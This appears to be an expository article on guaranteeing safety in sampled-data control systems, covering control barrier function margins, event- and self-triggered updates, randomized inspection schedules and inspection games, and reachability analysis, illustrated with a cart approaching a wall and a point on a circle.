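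A margin also keeps the system away from part of the safe set. Breeden and colleagues define the physical margin as the largest value of h at which the tightened rule forbids h from decreasing. For α(h) = ch, the Lipschitz method gives a physical margin of lTΔ/c, which shrinks in proportion to T. The second-derivative method gives T²η/(2γ), which shrinks in proportion to T², so sampling ten times as fast makes it a hundred times smaller.

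### The cart again

For the cart at the wall, only α(h) = 5d changes with the state, so l = 5. With Δ = 2 m/s and T = 0.1 s the Lipschitz margin is 5 × 0.1 × 2 = 1 m/s, and the rule becomes

u ≤ 5d − 1.

The permitted speed reaches zero at d = 0.2 m, which is how far the cart can travel at top speed in one period. This distance does not depend on the gain, because the gain cancels in lTΔ/c.

The second-derivative rule uses the fact that the cart's speed is constant while the controller holds its command. Then ḧ = 0, no margin is necessary, and with γ = 1 the rule is

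u ≤ d/T = 10d.

In words, the cart must not choose a speed that would take it past the wall before the next update. This is the distance from the wall, in metres, for a cart that starts 0.6 m away and always takes the highest speed that the rule allows:

| Time | Lipschitz margin, u ≤ 5d − 1 | Second derivative, u ≤ 10d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 s | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.2 s | 0.300 | 0.200 |
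| 0.3 s | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.4 s | 0.225 | 0 |

Under the second rule, the cart reaches the wall at 2 m/s and stops instantly, which only an idealised cart can do. Setting γ = ½ gives the original rule, u ≤ 5d, which proves that it was already safe for this cart at this sampling period. The Lipschitz method could not show this because it requires the barrier condition to hold at every instant, and the held command violates it immediately.

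If something other than the command could accelerate the cart toward the wall by up to 4 m/s² during the interval, η would be 4 and the margin would be ½ × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2 m/s. The cart would then have to stop 0.02 m short of the wall. With T = 0.01 s, it could come within 0.0002 m.

### The margins on a robot and a spacecraft

Breeden and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated unicycle, a standard model of a wheeled robot that drives forwards and turns. It could move at up to 5 units per second and had to get around an obstacle of radius 10. They also tested a method that takes the largest actual change in q over all the states the system can reach before the next sample. This table gives their margins for the unicycle, calculated for the worst state in the safe set:

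| Method | Controller margin, T = 0.1 | Physical margin, T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older exponential bound | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
| Lipschitz constants | 570 | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Largest change over reachable states | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 |
| Second derivative | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

The number in the first row is huge because of the exponential term, e^{l₂T}. The first two controller margins imply that l₂ is about 1,140 per second, so this term is about e¹¹⁴. The formula greatly overstates the danger because it assumes that the fastest change possible anywhere in the safe set happens everywhere in the set at once, and then compounds that rate over time.

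The physical margins are the smallest that each method could achieve with the best choice of α. The tests of the methods in the first three rows used α(h) = h, which makes the Lipschitz method's physical margin equal to its controller margin. The Lipschitz method is of little use here because it keeps the robot 570 units from an obstacle of radius 10. In the tests, the robot turned away from its target, even when the controller recalculated the Lipschitz margin at each step for the states within reach, which gives a smaller value. The robot reached the target with the methods in the last two rows.

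Breeden and colleagues then added a second obstacle that left a corridor only 0.3 units wide. The second-derivative method took the robot through with either a fixed or a recalculated margin, but the best of the other methods stopped it at the entrance. The margins in the table probably explain the difference, since a margin of about 0.5 on each side leaves no room in such a corridor, while 0.013 on each side leaves more than nine-tenths of it.

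In the other test, a spacecraft had to turn an instrument to a new direction while keeping it at least 36° away from an object such as the sun. The four fixed controller margins, in the same order as the table, were 14.2, 2.9, 0.88 and 0.12. With any of the first three, the spacecraft eventually drifted away from its target direction.

Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, extend these margins to cover bounded measurement error and outside disturbance. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.01 m and a disturbance can push the cart at up to 0.1 m/s, the true position may differ from the last reading by 0.01 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.1) = 0.22 m before the next reading. Their rule becomes u ≤ 5d − 1.2, where d is now the measured distance, and the cart halts at a reading of 0.24 m. Faster sampling reduces this difference, but the sensor's error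 remains. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) extends the approach to groups of robots in which some may be hostile.

### Commands that act through acceleration

The command set the speed of the cart at the wall directly, but in most vehicles it sets a force, which changes the distance only by changing the speed. For such a vehicle, b(x) = 0 when h is the distance, so the command drops out of the barrier condition. Control theorists say that the constraint has a high relative degree, meaning that one has to differentiate h more than once before the command appears.

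Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, avoid derivatives by predicting the next sample. In the simplest case, where h depends only on the state, the controller calculates what h will be after one period under each candidate command and accepts the command if

h(next) ≥ h(now) − γ(h(now)) + δ.

Here γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0 and |γ(h)| ≤ |h|, so from any safe state the condition ensures that h(next) ≥ δ. The buffer δ keeps the system safe between samples. If h changes by at most h̄ₓ per unit of state and the state moves at a speed of at most M, then h can change by at most h̄ₓMT in one sampling period T. If δ ≥ h̄ₓMT, a trajectory that ends the period with h ≥ δ cannot have had h below zero earlier in that period.

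A force changes the predicted position by ½T² times the acceleration, so the command appears in this condition whatever the relative degree. The method also handles rules that involve the command itself. In one example, a wheeled robot's risk of tipping over on uneven ground depends on the product of its commanded speed and turning rate. When the equations are too hard to solve exactly, the controller can linearise them, integrate them numerically or run many simulations in parallel, with an allowance for the error. For a common fourth-order integration method, the allowance is proportional to T⁵.

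The buffer is a rate bound, and is about as conservative as the Lipschitz margin. For the cart that chooses its speed, δ = 1 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m. With γ(h) = h, the most permissive choice, the rule is u ≤ 10d − 2, and the cart again stops at d = 0.2 m.

Looking one step ahead also doesn't ensure that the brakes are strong enough. A car moving at 20 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² needs 20 m to stop. At 10 m from a wall, with T = 0.1 s, its predicted distance after one period is 8 m even without braking. The buffer is only about 2.2 m, so with γ(h) = h the condition holds, although a crash is already inevitable. Tan and colleagues exclude such cases by definition, since h counts as a zero-order barrier function only if an acceptable command exists in every state. The distance to the wall does not qualify for this car, so the designer would have to find a function that accounts for the stopping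 distance.

Liu and colleagues approach the problem by building the stopping behaviour into a second function. For a cart that controls its acceleration, they would combine the distance d and the speed v into ψ = λd − v, with λ a positive constant. If ψ ≥ 0 at all times, the speed never exceeds λd and the cart cannot reach the wall. The acceleration affects ψ after a single derivative, and the controller must satisfy

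ψ̇(t_k) ≥ −((1 − e^{−λT})/T)ψ(t_k) + ½M̄T,

where M̄ bounds |ψ̈| over the coming interval. This is the second-derivative condition of Breeden and colleagues with ψ in place of h and γ = 1 − e^{−λT}. The sampling-aware method extends it to longer chains of such functions and to constraints that change over time, such as a deadline for reaching a target.

Liu and colleagues tested a sampling-aware method on a simulated unicycle that had to avoid a round obstacle and reach a region behind it within 5 seconds, with updates every 0.1 s. Under an ordinary high-order barrier method, which makes no correction for sampling, the robot hit the obstacle when it started facing it or 15° to one side. Under the sampling-aware method, the robot never hit the obstacle, but for all four starting directions the controller reached a point where no command satisfied all its conditions. This happened because the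 safety condition was too strict at the two smaller angles and the deadline was too tight at the two larger ones.

A relaxed version solved this. It multiplies e^{−λT} by a factor ω, which the controller may lower from 1 towards 0 when it would otherwise have no allowed input. At ω = 0 the condition has γ = 1, the most permissive value for which the proof still works, so the safety guarantee holds. The relaxed version reached the target safely from every starting direction, and later completed a 22-second course with three obstacles and three target regions. The tests did not include the methods of Tan and colleagues or Oruganti and colleagues, which handle constraints of high relative degree, although Liu and colleagues say that earlier methods for sampled systems could not.

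### Unknown constants and missing commands

All these guarantees depend on constants such as L_k, Δ, η and M̄, and on a command that satisfies the tightened rule. Both can be hard to obtain. Bahati and colleagues say that their constants are "difficult to find in practice" and that their error bound assumes the state always moves away from its last sample as fast as possible. They turn to event-triggered updates, which replace the fixed period with a test of the current state. Liu and colleagues estimate M̄ from three to five points in each interval. The largest value at those points is an upper bound only if the controller adds a correction for what may happen between them, and that correction contains another Lipschitz constant.

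Experimenters sometimes use a smaller buffer than their theory requires. Tan and colleagues simulated a vehicle with an initial speed of 2, a sampling period of 0.1 s and a buffer of 0.01. Their formula requires a buffer of at least 0.2 at that speed. The vehicle stayed safe, but their theorem does not explain why.

If the margin is too large, the machine may be unable to follow the rule. Suppose our cart cannot reverse and starts 0.1 m from the wall. The rule u ≤ 5d − 1 then requires a speed of −0.5 m/s or less, so the controller has no permitted command, even though standing still would be safe. Breeden and colleagues give a condition that rules this out for the second-derivative method. Suppose that in every safe state some command achieves ḣ ≥ −Γh + m, for fixed positive numbers Γ and m. Then a permitted command always exists as long as T is no larger than the smaller of γ/Γ and 2m/η,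 with η taken over the whole safe set. Here m is the machine's spare ability to retreat from the boundary, and a machine with a small m needs a short sampling period.

Brunke and colleagues showed how short the intervals must be for the guarantee to hold by applying such a calculation to a simple simulated system that controls its own acceleration. At 10,000 updates per second, they had to shrink their two barrier functions by only 0.0002 and 0.0007, and the guarantee held. With a single barrier function, no amount of shrinking was enough, because chattering made the controller's Lipschitz constant too large. At 100 updates per second, a more realistic rate for modest hardware, the shrunken sets left the controller with no permitted command even with two barrier functions. Yet when they skipped the shrinking at that rate, the system behaved much as it had before, and they suggest that lower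 rates may be enough in practice. The real quadrotor stayed in the safe set at 60 updates per second, which is consistent with this suggestion but is evidence only about similar flights.

One difficulty is that engineers often write h by hand and only later find out whether a suitable command exists. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, compute the barrier function and a controller together. This proves that, with continuous feedback, the controller can keep the system inside the certified region without exceeding its command limits. For a held command, they add the second-derivative margin of Breeden and colleagues and require the gain times the sampling period to be at most 1. For our cart at T = 0.1 s, that would allow any gain up to 10 per second.

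On models of a turning vehicle and a multirotor drone, the filter found a permitted command at every step and kept every tested trajectory safe. But the proof for continuous feedback doesn't automatically carry over to the tightened rule, so safety between samples is guaranteed only for intervals in which the filter has found a command.

A controller can also adjust its margin while the machine is running. Daş and colleagues did this with a crane, in what they describe as the first use of zero-order barrier functions on a physical system. The crane stood on a moving platform that imitated a ship at sea, and the controller's model of it was inexact. A fixed margin large enough for the worst waves would have made it hard to lower the load into a narrow opening, so the controller simulated random disturbances from the current state and used them to choose the margin. It worked well in trials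 with strong platform motion, but a margin chosen this way accounts only for the disturbances the controller sampled, and a worse one could exceed it.

Some recent systems do not guarantee safety between checks, and acknowledge this. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) is a method for robots that move among obstacles they cannot yet see, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. Its theorem covers every moment of a planned manoeuvre, but the software enforces the constraints only at finitely many moments, and the paper states that this "does not exclude intersample violations". The method was still good enough to run on real robots.

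## When should the next check happen?

A fixed sampling period has to be short enough for the most dangerous moment, so many checks happen when the system is in no danger. A cart 10 m from a wall, for example, gains little from ten position readings per second. An event-triggered controller instead updates only when a safety condition is about to fail, while a self-triggered controller uses each reading to calculate when it needs the next one. Random timing addresses a different problem, which is violations that happen in step with the checks.

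### Updating when a condition is about to fail

Bahati and colleagues let their controller hold each command for as long as

ḣ + α′(h) > 0,

and compute a new one when the left side falls to zero. Here ḣ is the rate of change of h under the held command, and α′ = (1 + r)α is a slightly looser version of the α in the barrier condition, with r > 0. If the controller always updates in time, the looser condition holds at every instant and the trajectory stays in the safe set.

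The cart approaches a wall at up to 2 m/s, and at each update it sets its speed u to at most 5d, where d is its distance from the wall. With r = 1, the trigger fires when 10d falls to the held speed u. A cart that starts 2 m away at full speed needs no update until it is 0.2 m from the wall, 0.9 s later. A controller with a 0.1 s period would have updated nine times in those 0.9 s. The cart then slows to 1 m/s, and the trigger fires again 0.1 s later, at 0.1 m. From then on, the distance and the speed both halve every 0.1 s, so the cart never reaches the wall.

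The slack r is essential here because, with r = 0, a cart moving at the highest permitted speed near the wall would have no slack, and the trigger would fire again immediately.

### Zeno behaviour

An event-triggered controller may require infinitely many updates in a finite time, which no computer can carry out. Suppose a cart drives at a constant 1 m/s towards a wall 1 m away, and its controller updates each time the distance to the wall halves. The updates come after 0.5 s, another 0.25 s, another 0.125 s and so on, so infinitely many of them fall within the first second. Control theorists call this Zeno behaviour, after Zeno's paradoxes of motion.

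A minimum gap τ between updates rules this out, because at most t/τ + 1 updates then fit into a time t. Bahati and colleagues prove that their trigger has a minimum gap when used with their adjusted controller, which pushes the system away from the boundary. If the condition always stays true for some fixed period after an update, the trigger cannot fire before that period ends. This holds even if the designer doesn't know how long the period is.

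A system can avoid Zeno behaviour and still have no minimum gap between checks. Gaps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 seconds and so on add up to an infinite time, but they eventually become too short for any computer. *Safety-Critical Event Triggered Control via Input-to-State Safe Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Ong and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a safe system with this defect. Its safe set is a disc of radius 1, and the state circles the centre while drifting towards the edge, which it never reaches. The trigger allows a hold error proportional to h, which falls to zero at the edge. The state keeps circling at a speed of about 1, so the error grows as fast as before and reaches the shrinking limit sooner after each check. With one choice of constants, the gap is about h/4 time units, or 0.0025 when h = 0.01.

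This difficulty is specific to safety. As a system approaches a resting point, its controller can tolerate less error, but the system also slows down. A system need not slow down along the boundary of a safe set.

Taylor and colleagues solve the problem with a reserve, ρ > 0. They require

ḣ ≥ −α(h) + ρ − L‖e‖,

where L measures how strongly the hold error e can lower ḣ. (Their version allows more general functions of the error.) The controller can then wait until the error reaches ρ/L, even at the boundary. If the state moves at a speed of at most F, that takes at least ρ/(LF).

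A system without such a reserve can gain one by accepting a slightly larger safe set, h ≥ −b. For the disc, setting b = 0.01 gives a minimum gap between checks of about 0.005 time units, and a larger b lengthens it. The adjusted controller of Bahati and colleagues would give this system a minimum gap without enlarging the disc, because the command can always change h at the disc's edge.

### Who watches the trigger?

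Event-triggering reduces the number of control updates, but ḣ + α′(h) must still be monitored continuously. A digital device can only evaluate it at intervals, and the condition may fail between two evaluations, so the trigger now has the inter-sample problem that the controller had.

*Periodic event-triggered control* (Heemels, Postoyan and colleagues, 2015) proposes evaluating the trigger at a fixed period and deciding each time whether to update. This reduces communication and changes of command, but not measurements. By itself it does not restore the guarantee. Suppose the cart's software evaluates the trigger every 0.05 s, and at one evaluation the cart is 0.22 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s. Since 10 × 0.22 is more than 2, the software leaves the speed unchanged. At the next evaluation the cart is 0.12 m from the wall and has been violating the condition for 0.04 s.

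The remedy is to check at each evaluation whether the condition could fail before the next one. For the cart, this means requiring 10(d − 0.05u) ≥ u, so at 2 m/s it must slow down if it is less than 0.3 m from the wall at any evaluation. The evaluation period must also be no longer than the minimum gap, or the condition might fail before the first evaluation after an update.

Borgers, Postoyan and colleagues turn this idea into a general method in *Periodic event-triggered control of nonlinear systems using overapproximation techniques*. They bound the trigger function's future values by the solution of a linear equation, then enclose that solution over the whole interval so that the software has only finitely many inequalities to test. In a simulation with evaluations every 0.005 time units, the original trigger let its condition fail between updates, while the redesigned trigger kept that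 condition true throughout. The simulation concerned stability, but the theorem applies to any sufficiently smooth trigger function that meets its conditions, so the method could also protect a barrier condition.

The method saves more updates when the bound is tighter. With continuous monitoring, the first ten updates were 0.0757 apart on average. The redesigned trigger averaged 0.0730 with a bound on the third derivative of the trigger function, but only 0.0380 with a cruder bound on the second derivative. When the evaluations were 0.010 apart, the crudest version updated at every one and so saved none.

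### Calculating the next check in advance

A self-triggered controller does not watch anything between updates. If its clearance is d and the closing speed cannot exceed v, then after τ seconds the clearance is at least d − vτ. The next check must therefore come within

d/v.

For the cart with a top speed of 2 m/s, the limit is 0.3 s at a distance of 0.6 m and 0.05 s at 0.1 m, assuming the cart can stop instantly. If it brakes with deceleration a, the controller has to subtract the stopping distance, and the limit becomes (d − v²/(2a))/v. With a = 4 m/s², the cart needs 0.5 m to stop, so at 0.6 m it must check again within 0.05 s.

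The simple rule can produce Zeno behaviour. If the cart moves at 1 m/s, half its top speed, it covers half the remaining distance to the wall during each wait. If it starts 0.6 m from the wall, the controller would schedule infinitely many checks in 0.6 s. Stopping the cart whenever a check finds it within 0.02 m of the wall prevents this and keeps checks at least 0.02/2 = 0.01 s apart.

Yang, Belta and Tron, in *Self-triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems Using Control Barrier Functions*, calculate such a "safe period" for more general systems. Let s₀ be the speed of the state just after an update, and let L limit how much that speed can change per unit of distance travelled while the command stays constant. After τ seconds, the state has moved at most

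(s₀/L)(e^{Lτ} − 1).

The controller uses this distance to find the lowest value that the barrier condition could take at each later time. The safe period ends when that value reaches zero. The bound on the distance grows exponentially, like the one that gave the enormous margin for the unicycle, but it can be tight over a short interval. With L = 1 per second, it is about 17% larger than s₀τ after 0.3 s and more than six times s₀τ after 3 s. The controller also calculates how long the current command will keep bringing the system closer to its target, and updates the command when either that period or the safe period ends, whichever comes first.

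Yang and colleagues tested the method in one simulation, in which the controller set an object's acceleration and had to keep its position between −10 and 10. The object started at 6 with a velocity of 5, moving away from its target at −7. With updates every 0.75 s, it overshot the target and crossed the limit at −10 between the third and fourth seconds. With self-triggered updates, it stayed within the limits. These updates became more frequent as the object neared −10 and settled at one every 0.317 s near the target.

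The simulation shows that a fixed period of 0.75 s was too long for this system. Yang and colleagues did not try a shorter one, such as 0.3 s, so we can't conclude that self-triggering needs fewer updates. As printed, their expression for the rate of change of the position constraint also swaps the two gains. If the simulation used that version, its safe periods were not the ones the theory requires. Taylor and colleagues also point out that the proof of a minimum interval covers the approach to the target but not the approach to the safety limit.

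Self-triggering lets sensors and radios switch off between checks, but the controller cannot respond to a disturbance during the wait. The speed bound v must therefore allow for anything that might push the cart before the next check, and a cautious v makes the waits short. If the cart moves at 0.5 m/s and v is set to 2 m/s, the controller checks after a quarter of the time it could have waited. Borgers and colleagues note that a loose bound does less harm in periodic event-triggering, which only has to predict as far as the next evaluation.

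### The chance of catching a short violation

All these methods rely on a model of the system. Without one, a monitor may have to settle for a probability of detecting violations.

Suppose checks come every T seconds and a violation lasts s seconds. If its start is random relative to the checks, the wait from the start of the violation to the next check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. The check catches the violation if that wait is no longer than s, so the probability of detection is

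min(1, s/T).

As shown earlier, a 0.05 s crossing escapes detection half the time when T = 0.1 s. If ten such crossings start at independent times, they all escape with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. But if a machine crosses the strip once every 0.1 s, each crossing falls at the same point between checks, so the checks catch either all of them or none, however long the crossings continue.

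Random checks break this pattern. In the simplest random schedule, a check is equally likely at every instant, whatever has happened before, and checks come every T seconds on average. The probability that no check falls within a given s-second interval is e^{−s/T}, so the schedule catches a violation lasting s seconds with probability 1 − e^{−s/T}.

| Length of violation | Fixed period, random start | Fixed period, violation timed to avoid checks | Random checks |
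|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 T | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.5 T | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| T | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| 2T | 100% | 100% | 86% |

Random checks are worse at catching long violations, because they sometimes leave long gaps. They also suit control badly, because a margin has to cover the longest possible gap and this schedule puts no limit on gap length. A compromise is to choose each gap at random between 0.05 s and 0.1 s. The margin for 0.1 s then remains valid, although anyone who notices a check knows that there won't be another for at least 0.05 s.

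Predictable timing can be a security weakness in control systems too. Sain, Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, warn that attackers can infer when a regular control task runs and time an attack on it. Earlier defences randomised or isolated the tasks but typically ignored how this affected the controller. Sain and colleagues propose a scheduling method that accounts for both deadlines and control performance.

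### When the inspected party can choose its moment

In an inspection game, a person or organisation times a violation to avoid detection. *Imperfect Inspection Games* describes how the theory of these games developed from a maintenance problem. Derman asked when to inspect a machine that might have stopped working, if inspections and undetected failures both cost money. Diamond then replaced the machine with an operator who acts strategically.

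*Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* considers an inspector who has exactly N inspections and must choose the random schedule with the smallest worst-case expected loss from late detection. For the case of one inspection, suppose an inspector visits a plant once during the year and again at year-end. As in a model by Krieger, each visit detects any violation already under way, and the inspector wants to minimise the delay before detection.

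If the plant's operator knows that the visit comes at mid-year, the longest possible delay is six months. A random visit can reduce the expected delay. Suppose the visit comes at time x, in years, with probability density 1/(1 − x) from x = 0 to x = 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63. If the operator postpones a violation from t by a short time dt, the delay falls by dt, but there is a chance dt/(1 − t) that the visit comes in that time and the violation then goes undetected for the remaining 1 − t. These two effects cancel, so the expected delay is the same for any start in the first 0.63 of the year, and a later start gives a shorter one. That expected delay is 1/e of a year, or about 4.4 months, and no other schedule guarantees less. However, the visit may come on the first day, and a violation that starts soon afterwards then lasts almost the whole year.

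This advantage disappears if the operator can see the visit and respond to it. Let m be the average time of the visit. An operator who starts at once has an expected delay of m, and one who waits for the visit and starts right after it has an expected delay of 1 − m. One of these is always at least half a year, so no random schedule can do better than the fixed mid-year visit.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a game devised by Melvin Dresher, in which the inspector has fewer inspections than periods and the inspected party, who can count the inspections, commits at most one violation. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the violator scores 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for none. If the inspector chooses the period by tossing a fair coin, the violator can wait to see whether the first period is inspected. Half the time it is, which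 leaves the second period free, so waiting has an expected score of 1/2. If the inspector instead inspects the first period with probability 1/3, waiting yields only 1/3, and violating at once yields the same, 2/3 − 1/3. The inspector should therefore usually save the inspection for the second period, because an unused inspection still deters violations.

Some violations must also be detected within a certain time, which *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the critical time. The paper counts a violation as deterred if the violator expects to gain less from it than from behaving legally. If a successful violation is worth g and a detected one brings a penalty c, the detection probability must exceed g/(g + c). When the penalty is nine times the gain, this threshold is 10%, so evenly spaced checks less than ten minutes apart, starting at a random time, would deter a one-minute violation.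 Penalties have no effect on a faulty machine, and only checks no further apart than the critical time can guarantee timely detection.

### Sharing one processor

Flexible timing is most useful when several controllers compete for the same computer. *Resource-Aware Rate-Adaptive Control* (Domenighini, Pazzaglia and colleagues) simulates three mobile robots that share a processor. Each update takes 0.05 s to calculate, so if all three robots need frequent updates, each can have one only every 0.15 s. Before calculating a robot's update, the software finds the shortest interval that would let every robot meet its deadlines. It then chooses that robot's next command and next interval together, with the interval limited to 0.4 s.

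| | Variable interval | Fixed, 0.25 s | Fixed, 0.15 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average processor use | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Control energy (weighted) | 2.11 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| Time to finish | 6.1 s | 6.6 s | 7.4 s |

The robots updated more often near obstacles and finished sooner than with either fixed interval. An interval of 0.4 s left the controller without a permitted command near the obstacles, and one of 0.05 s required more computation than the processor could handle. The robots reached their obstacles at different times, which is the best case for sharing a processor. If all three were in danger at once, the method could not give each more than one update per 0.15 s, and Domenighini and colleagues acknowledge that some might then have no permitted command. A designer who uses variable timing to reduce the average load on a processor therefore still has to provide for the peak load.

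Their safety condition also applies only to the predicted state at the next update, so a robot could clip an obstacle between updates. They note that shorter intervals make such violations smaller, but they designed their method to lengthen the intervals when it calculates that the robot is safe. A buffer like that of Tan and colleagues, recalculated for each interval, could prevent these violations, though the robot would lose some room to manoeuvre.

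A controller that gets more computing time only once it is in danger may also get it too late. *Predictive Allocation of Computational Resources for Model Predictive Controllers* (Domenighini, Kaheni and colleagues) therefore allocates computing time by predicting future needs. *Integrated Real-Time Control and Scheduling for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sudvarg, Clark and Gill, 2025) lets the required update period change with the system's state, and includes the timing needed to switch safely from a high-performance controller to a more cautious backup.

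Another way to save computing time is to let controllers miss some deadlines. In *A Formal Approach towards Safe and Stable Schedule Synthesis in Weakly Hard Control Systems*, Banerjee, Duggirala and colleagues consider tasks that must meet at least m of every k consecutive deadlines. For m = 5 and k = 10, there are 638 acceptable patterns of hits and misses. They pick one pattern per task instead of verifying them all, choosing one that keeps the system's behaviour close to what it would be with no misses. They then search for a schedule that fits every task. They tested the method on 15 automotive control systems.

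The model covers only the sampling instants, and missed deadlines lengthen the time between updates. If a controller with sampling period T must meet at least m of every k deadlines, it can miss k − m in a row and hold one command for (k − m + 1)T. A cart with a 0.1 s period that may miss one deadline in three could therefore go 0.2 s without an update. If its top speed is 2 m/s, a margin based on that speed would have to grow from 0.2 m to 0.4 m.

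## How can a computation prove safety over a whole stretch of time?

A computer cannot test a trajectory at every instant, so reachability analysis calculates a region that contains the trajectory for a whole interval. If every state in that region is safe, the system is safe throughout the interval. The method needs a model of the system, but one calculation can cover every permitted starting state and every disturbance within known bounds.

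### Building a reach tube

In a system ẋ = Ax + u, the matrix A describes how the state x changes without input, and the input u may vary in any way within a known set U. The system starts somewhere in a set X₀, and we want to show that every trajectory stays in the safe set C until some final time.

Software usually cannot compute the exact set of reachable states, so it computes a larger one. It divides time into steps of length δ and finds a set Ω₀ that contains every state the system can occupy during the first step, a set Ω₁ for the next, and so on. Together these sets form a reach tube.

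Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, start from this enclosure:

Ω₀ = CH(X₀, e^{Aδ}X₀ ⊕ E ⊕ δU ⊕ E_U).

The matrix e^{Aδ} maps each state to the state a time δ later if there is no input, so e^{Aδ}X₀ is the starting set X₀ after that time. The symbol ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. CH is the convex hull, the smallest set without dents or holes that contains both sets in the brackets. It includes the straight line segment from each starting state to its corresponding end state.

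Real trajectories curve, and the term E allows for this. Without an input, the velocity is Ax and the acceleration is A²x, so over a short step the trajectory can bend away from a straight line by at most about δ²/2 times the acceleration. To include the smaller effects of changes in the acceleration, the software uses the matrix

Φ = (δ²/2)I + (δ³/6)|A| + (δ⁴/24)|A|² + …,

where I is the identity matrix and |A| is A without its minus signs. It puts a box centred on zero around the accelerations A²X₀, multiplies the box by Φ, and takes a box around the result.

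The remaining terms cover the input. A constant push u moves the state by about δu in one step, which gives δU. The system also turns or stretches the effect of the push during the step, and E_U accounts for that. Its formula is that of E with AU in place of A²X₀.

The software can now move the first set forward instead of enclosing each step from scratch:

Ω_k = e^{Akδ}Ω₀ ⊕ Ψ_k,

where Ψ_k contains the accumulated effects of all inputs before time kδ. If every Ω_k lies inside C, the system is safe at every instant up to the final time.

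The shape of the sets matters when the software moves them. If it stored each set as an upright box, a square that turned by 45° would need a box √2 times as wide. If the software drew a new box after each turn, eight turns would bring the square back to where it started in a box 16 times as wide. Many tools avoid this by using zonotopes, shapes made by adding line segments together. A matrix turns a zonotope into another zonotope exactly, by acting on each segment. To test a zonotope against a flat boundary, the software only has to add up how far its centre and segments extend perpendicular to the boundary.

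### A point on a circle

Suppose a point moves around a circle of radius 1 m at 1 m/s. Its coordinates p and q satisfy ṗ = −q and q̇ = p. It starts at an angle of −0.1 radians, just below the rightmost point of the circle, and after 0.2 s it is at 0.1 radians, just above that point. At both times p = cos 0.1 ≈ 0.995 m, but halfway between them p = 1 m.

With δ = 0.2 s, the midpoint of the straight chord between the two positions is 1 − cos 0.1 ≈ 0.005 m from the arc. The acceleration is 1 m/s² towards the centre, so E extends about δ²/2 = 0.02 m to either side. The formula adds E only at the far end of the chord, so the hull's allowance halfway along is 0.01 m, which is twice the gap. The allowance covers the gap along the whole step, because at a fraction s of the way the gap is about s(1 − s)δ²/2 and the allowance is at least sδ²/2.

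The tube therefore contains the arc, but it also extends to p = 1.015 m, which the point never reaches. Taking two steps of 0.1 s lowers this upper bound to 1.005 m, because the error term shrinks with the square of δ. The table compares the results for two safety limits on p.

| | Largest p | Limit of 0.998 m | Limit of 1.01 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions at 0 s and 0.2 s only | 0.995 m | no violation found | no violation found |
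| Actual motion | 1.000 m | violated | safe |
| Reach tube, one step of 0.2 s | 1.015 m | not proved safe | not proved safe |
| Reach tube, two steps of 0.1 s | 1.005 m | not proved safe | proved safe |

If a disturbance could also push the point at up to 0.1 m/s along each axis, δU would add 0.02 m to the one-step tube and E_U would add about 0.002 m.

### Every starting state, but only at the steps

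Some tools cover every starting state and input but not the time between steps. In *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, Bak and Duggirala (2017) compute all the states that any fixed-step simulation could record if the input stays constant during each step. This works because the system is linear. Without inputs, a system with n state variables needs only n + 1 simulations, one from the origin and one from a unit distance along each axis. The outcome for any other starting state is a combination of these. Bak and Duggirala then use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to check whether any combination of starting state and inputs leads to an unsafe state at one of the steps.

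For the circling point, this would be the first row of the table, and it would miss the violation of the 0.998 m limit. Bak and Duggirala acknowledge that tools which cover all times may catch errors between steps that theirs misses. The advantages of their method are that it can handle large models and produce counterexamples. They checked a model with 10,914 state variables in about six and a half hours, and for each violation they found, the software gave the starting state and inputs that caused it.

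One of Bak and Duggirala's models describes how a module of the International Space Station vibrates. Its original safety limit, ±0.0005 on one output, came from simulations with constant inputs. They found a sequence of changing inputs that broke this limit after 13.71 time units, and a separate high-accuracy simulation confirmed the violation. A tool that searches for violations by repeated simulation had found none in 2,000 runs, which took four and a half hours. Trying every extreme combination of starting state and inputs would have taken about 10²⁵⁵⁷ simulations.

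With a looser limit of ±0.0007, they found no violation at any of the steps, which were 0.005 time units apart. Bjørn and colleagues later proved that this limit also holds between the steps.

### Choosing steps by the distance to danger

A fixed step has to be short enough for the moment when the tube comes closest to the unsafe region. Many adaptive methods vary the step to keep the approximation error below a chosen value, but the user has to guess how small an error the proof will need. Bjørn and colleagues instead base the step on the safety limit. Their software tries a long step and halves it if the resulting set is not entirely safe. When it has not had to shorten any of the last four steps, it tries doubling the step. This resembles the self-triggered controller, which waits longer between checks when its cart is far from the wall, but here the checks are calculations about a model.

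Changing the step δ normally requires recalculating e^{Aδ}, which is slow for large systems. Each permitted step is twice the one before, so the software calculates this matrix only for the shortest step and squares it repeatedly to get the others, using e^{2Aδ} = (e^{Aδ})².

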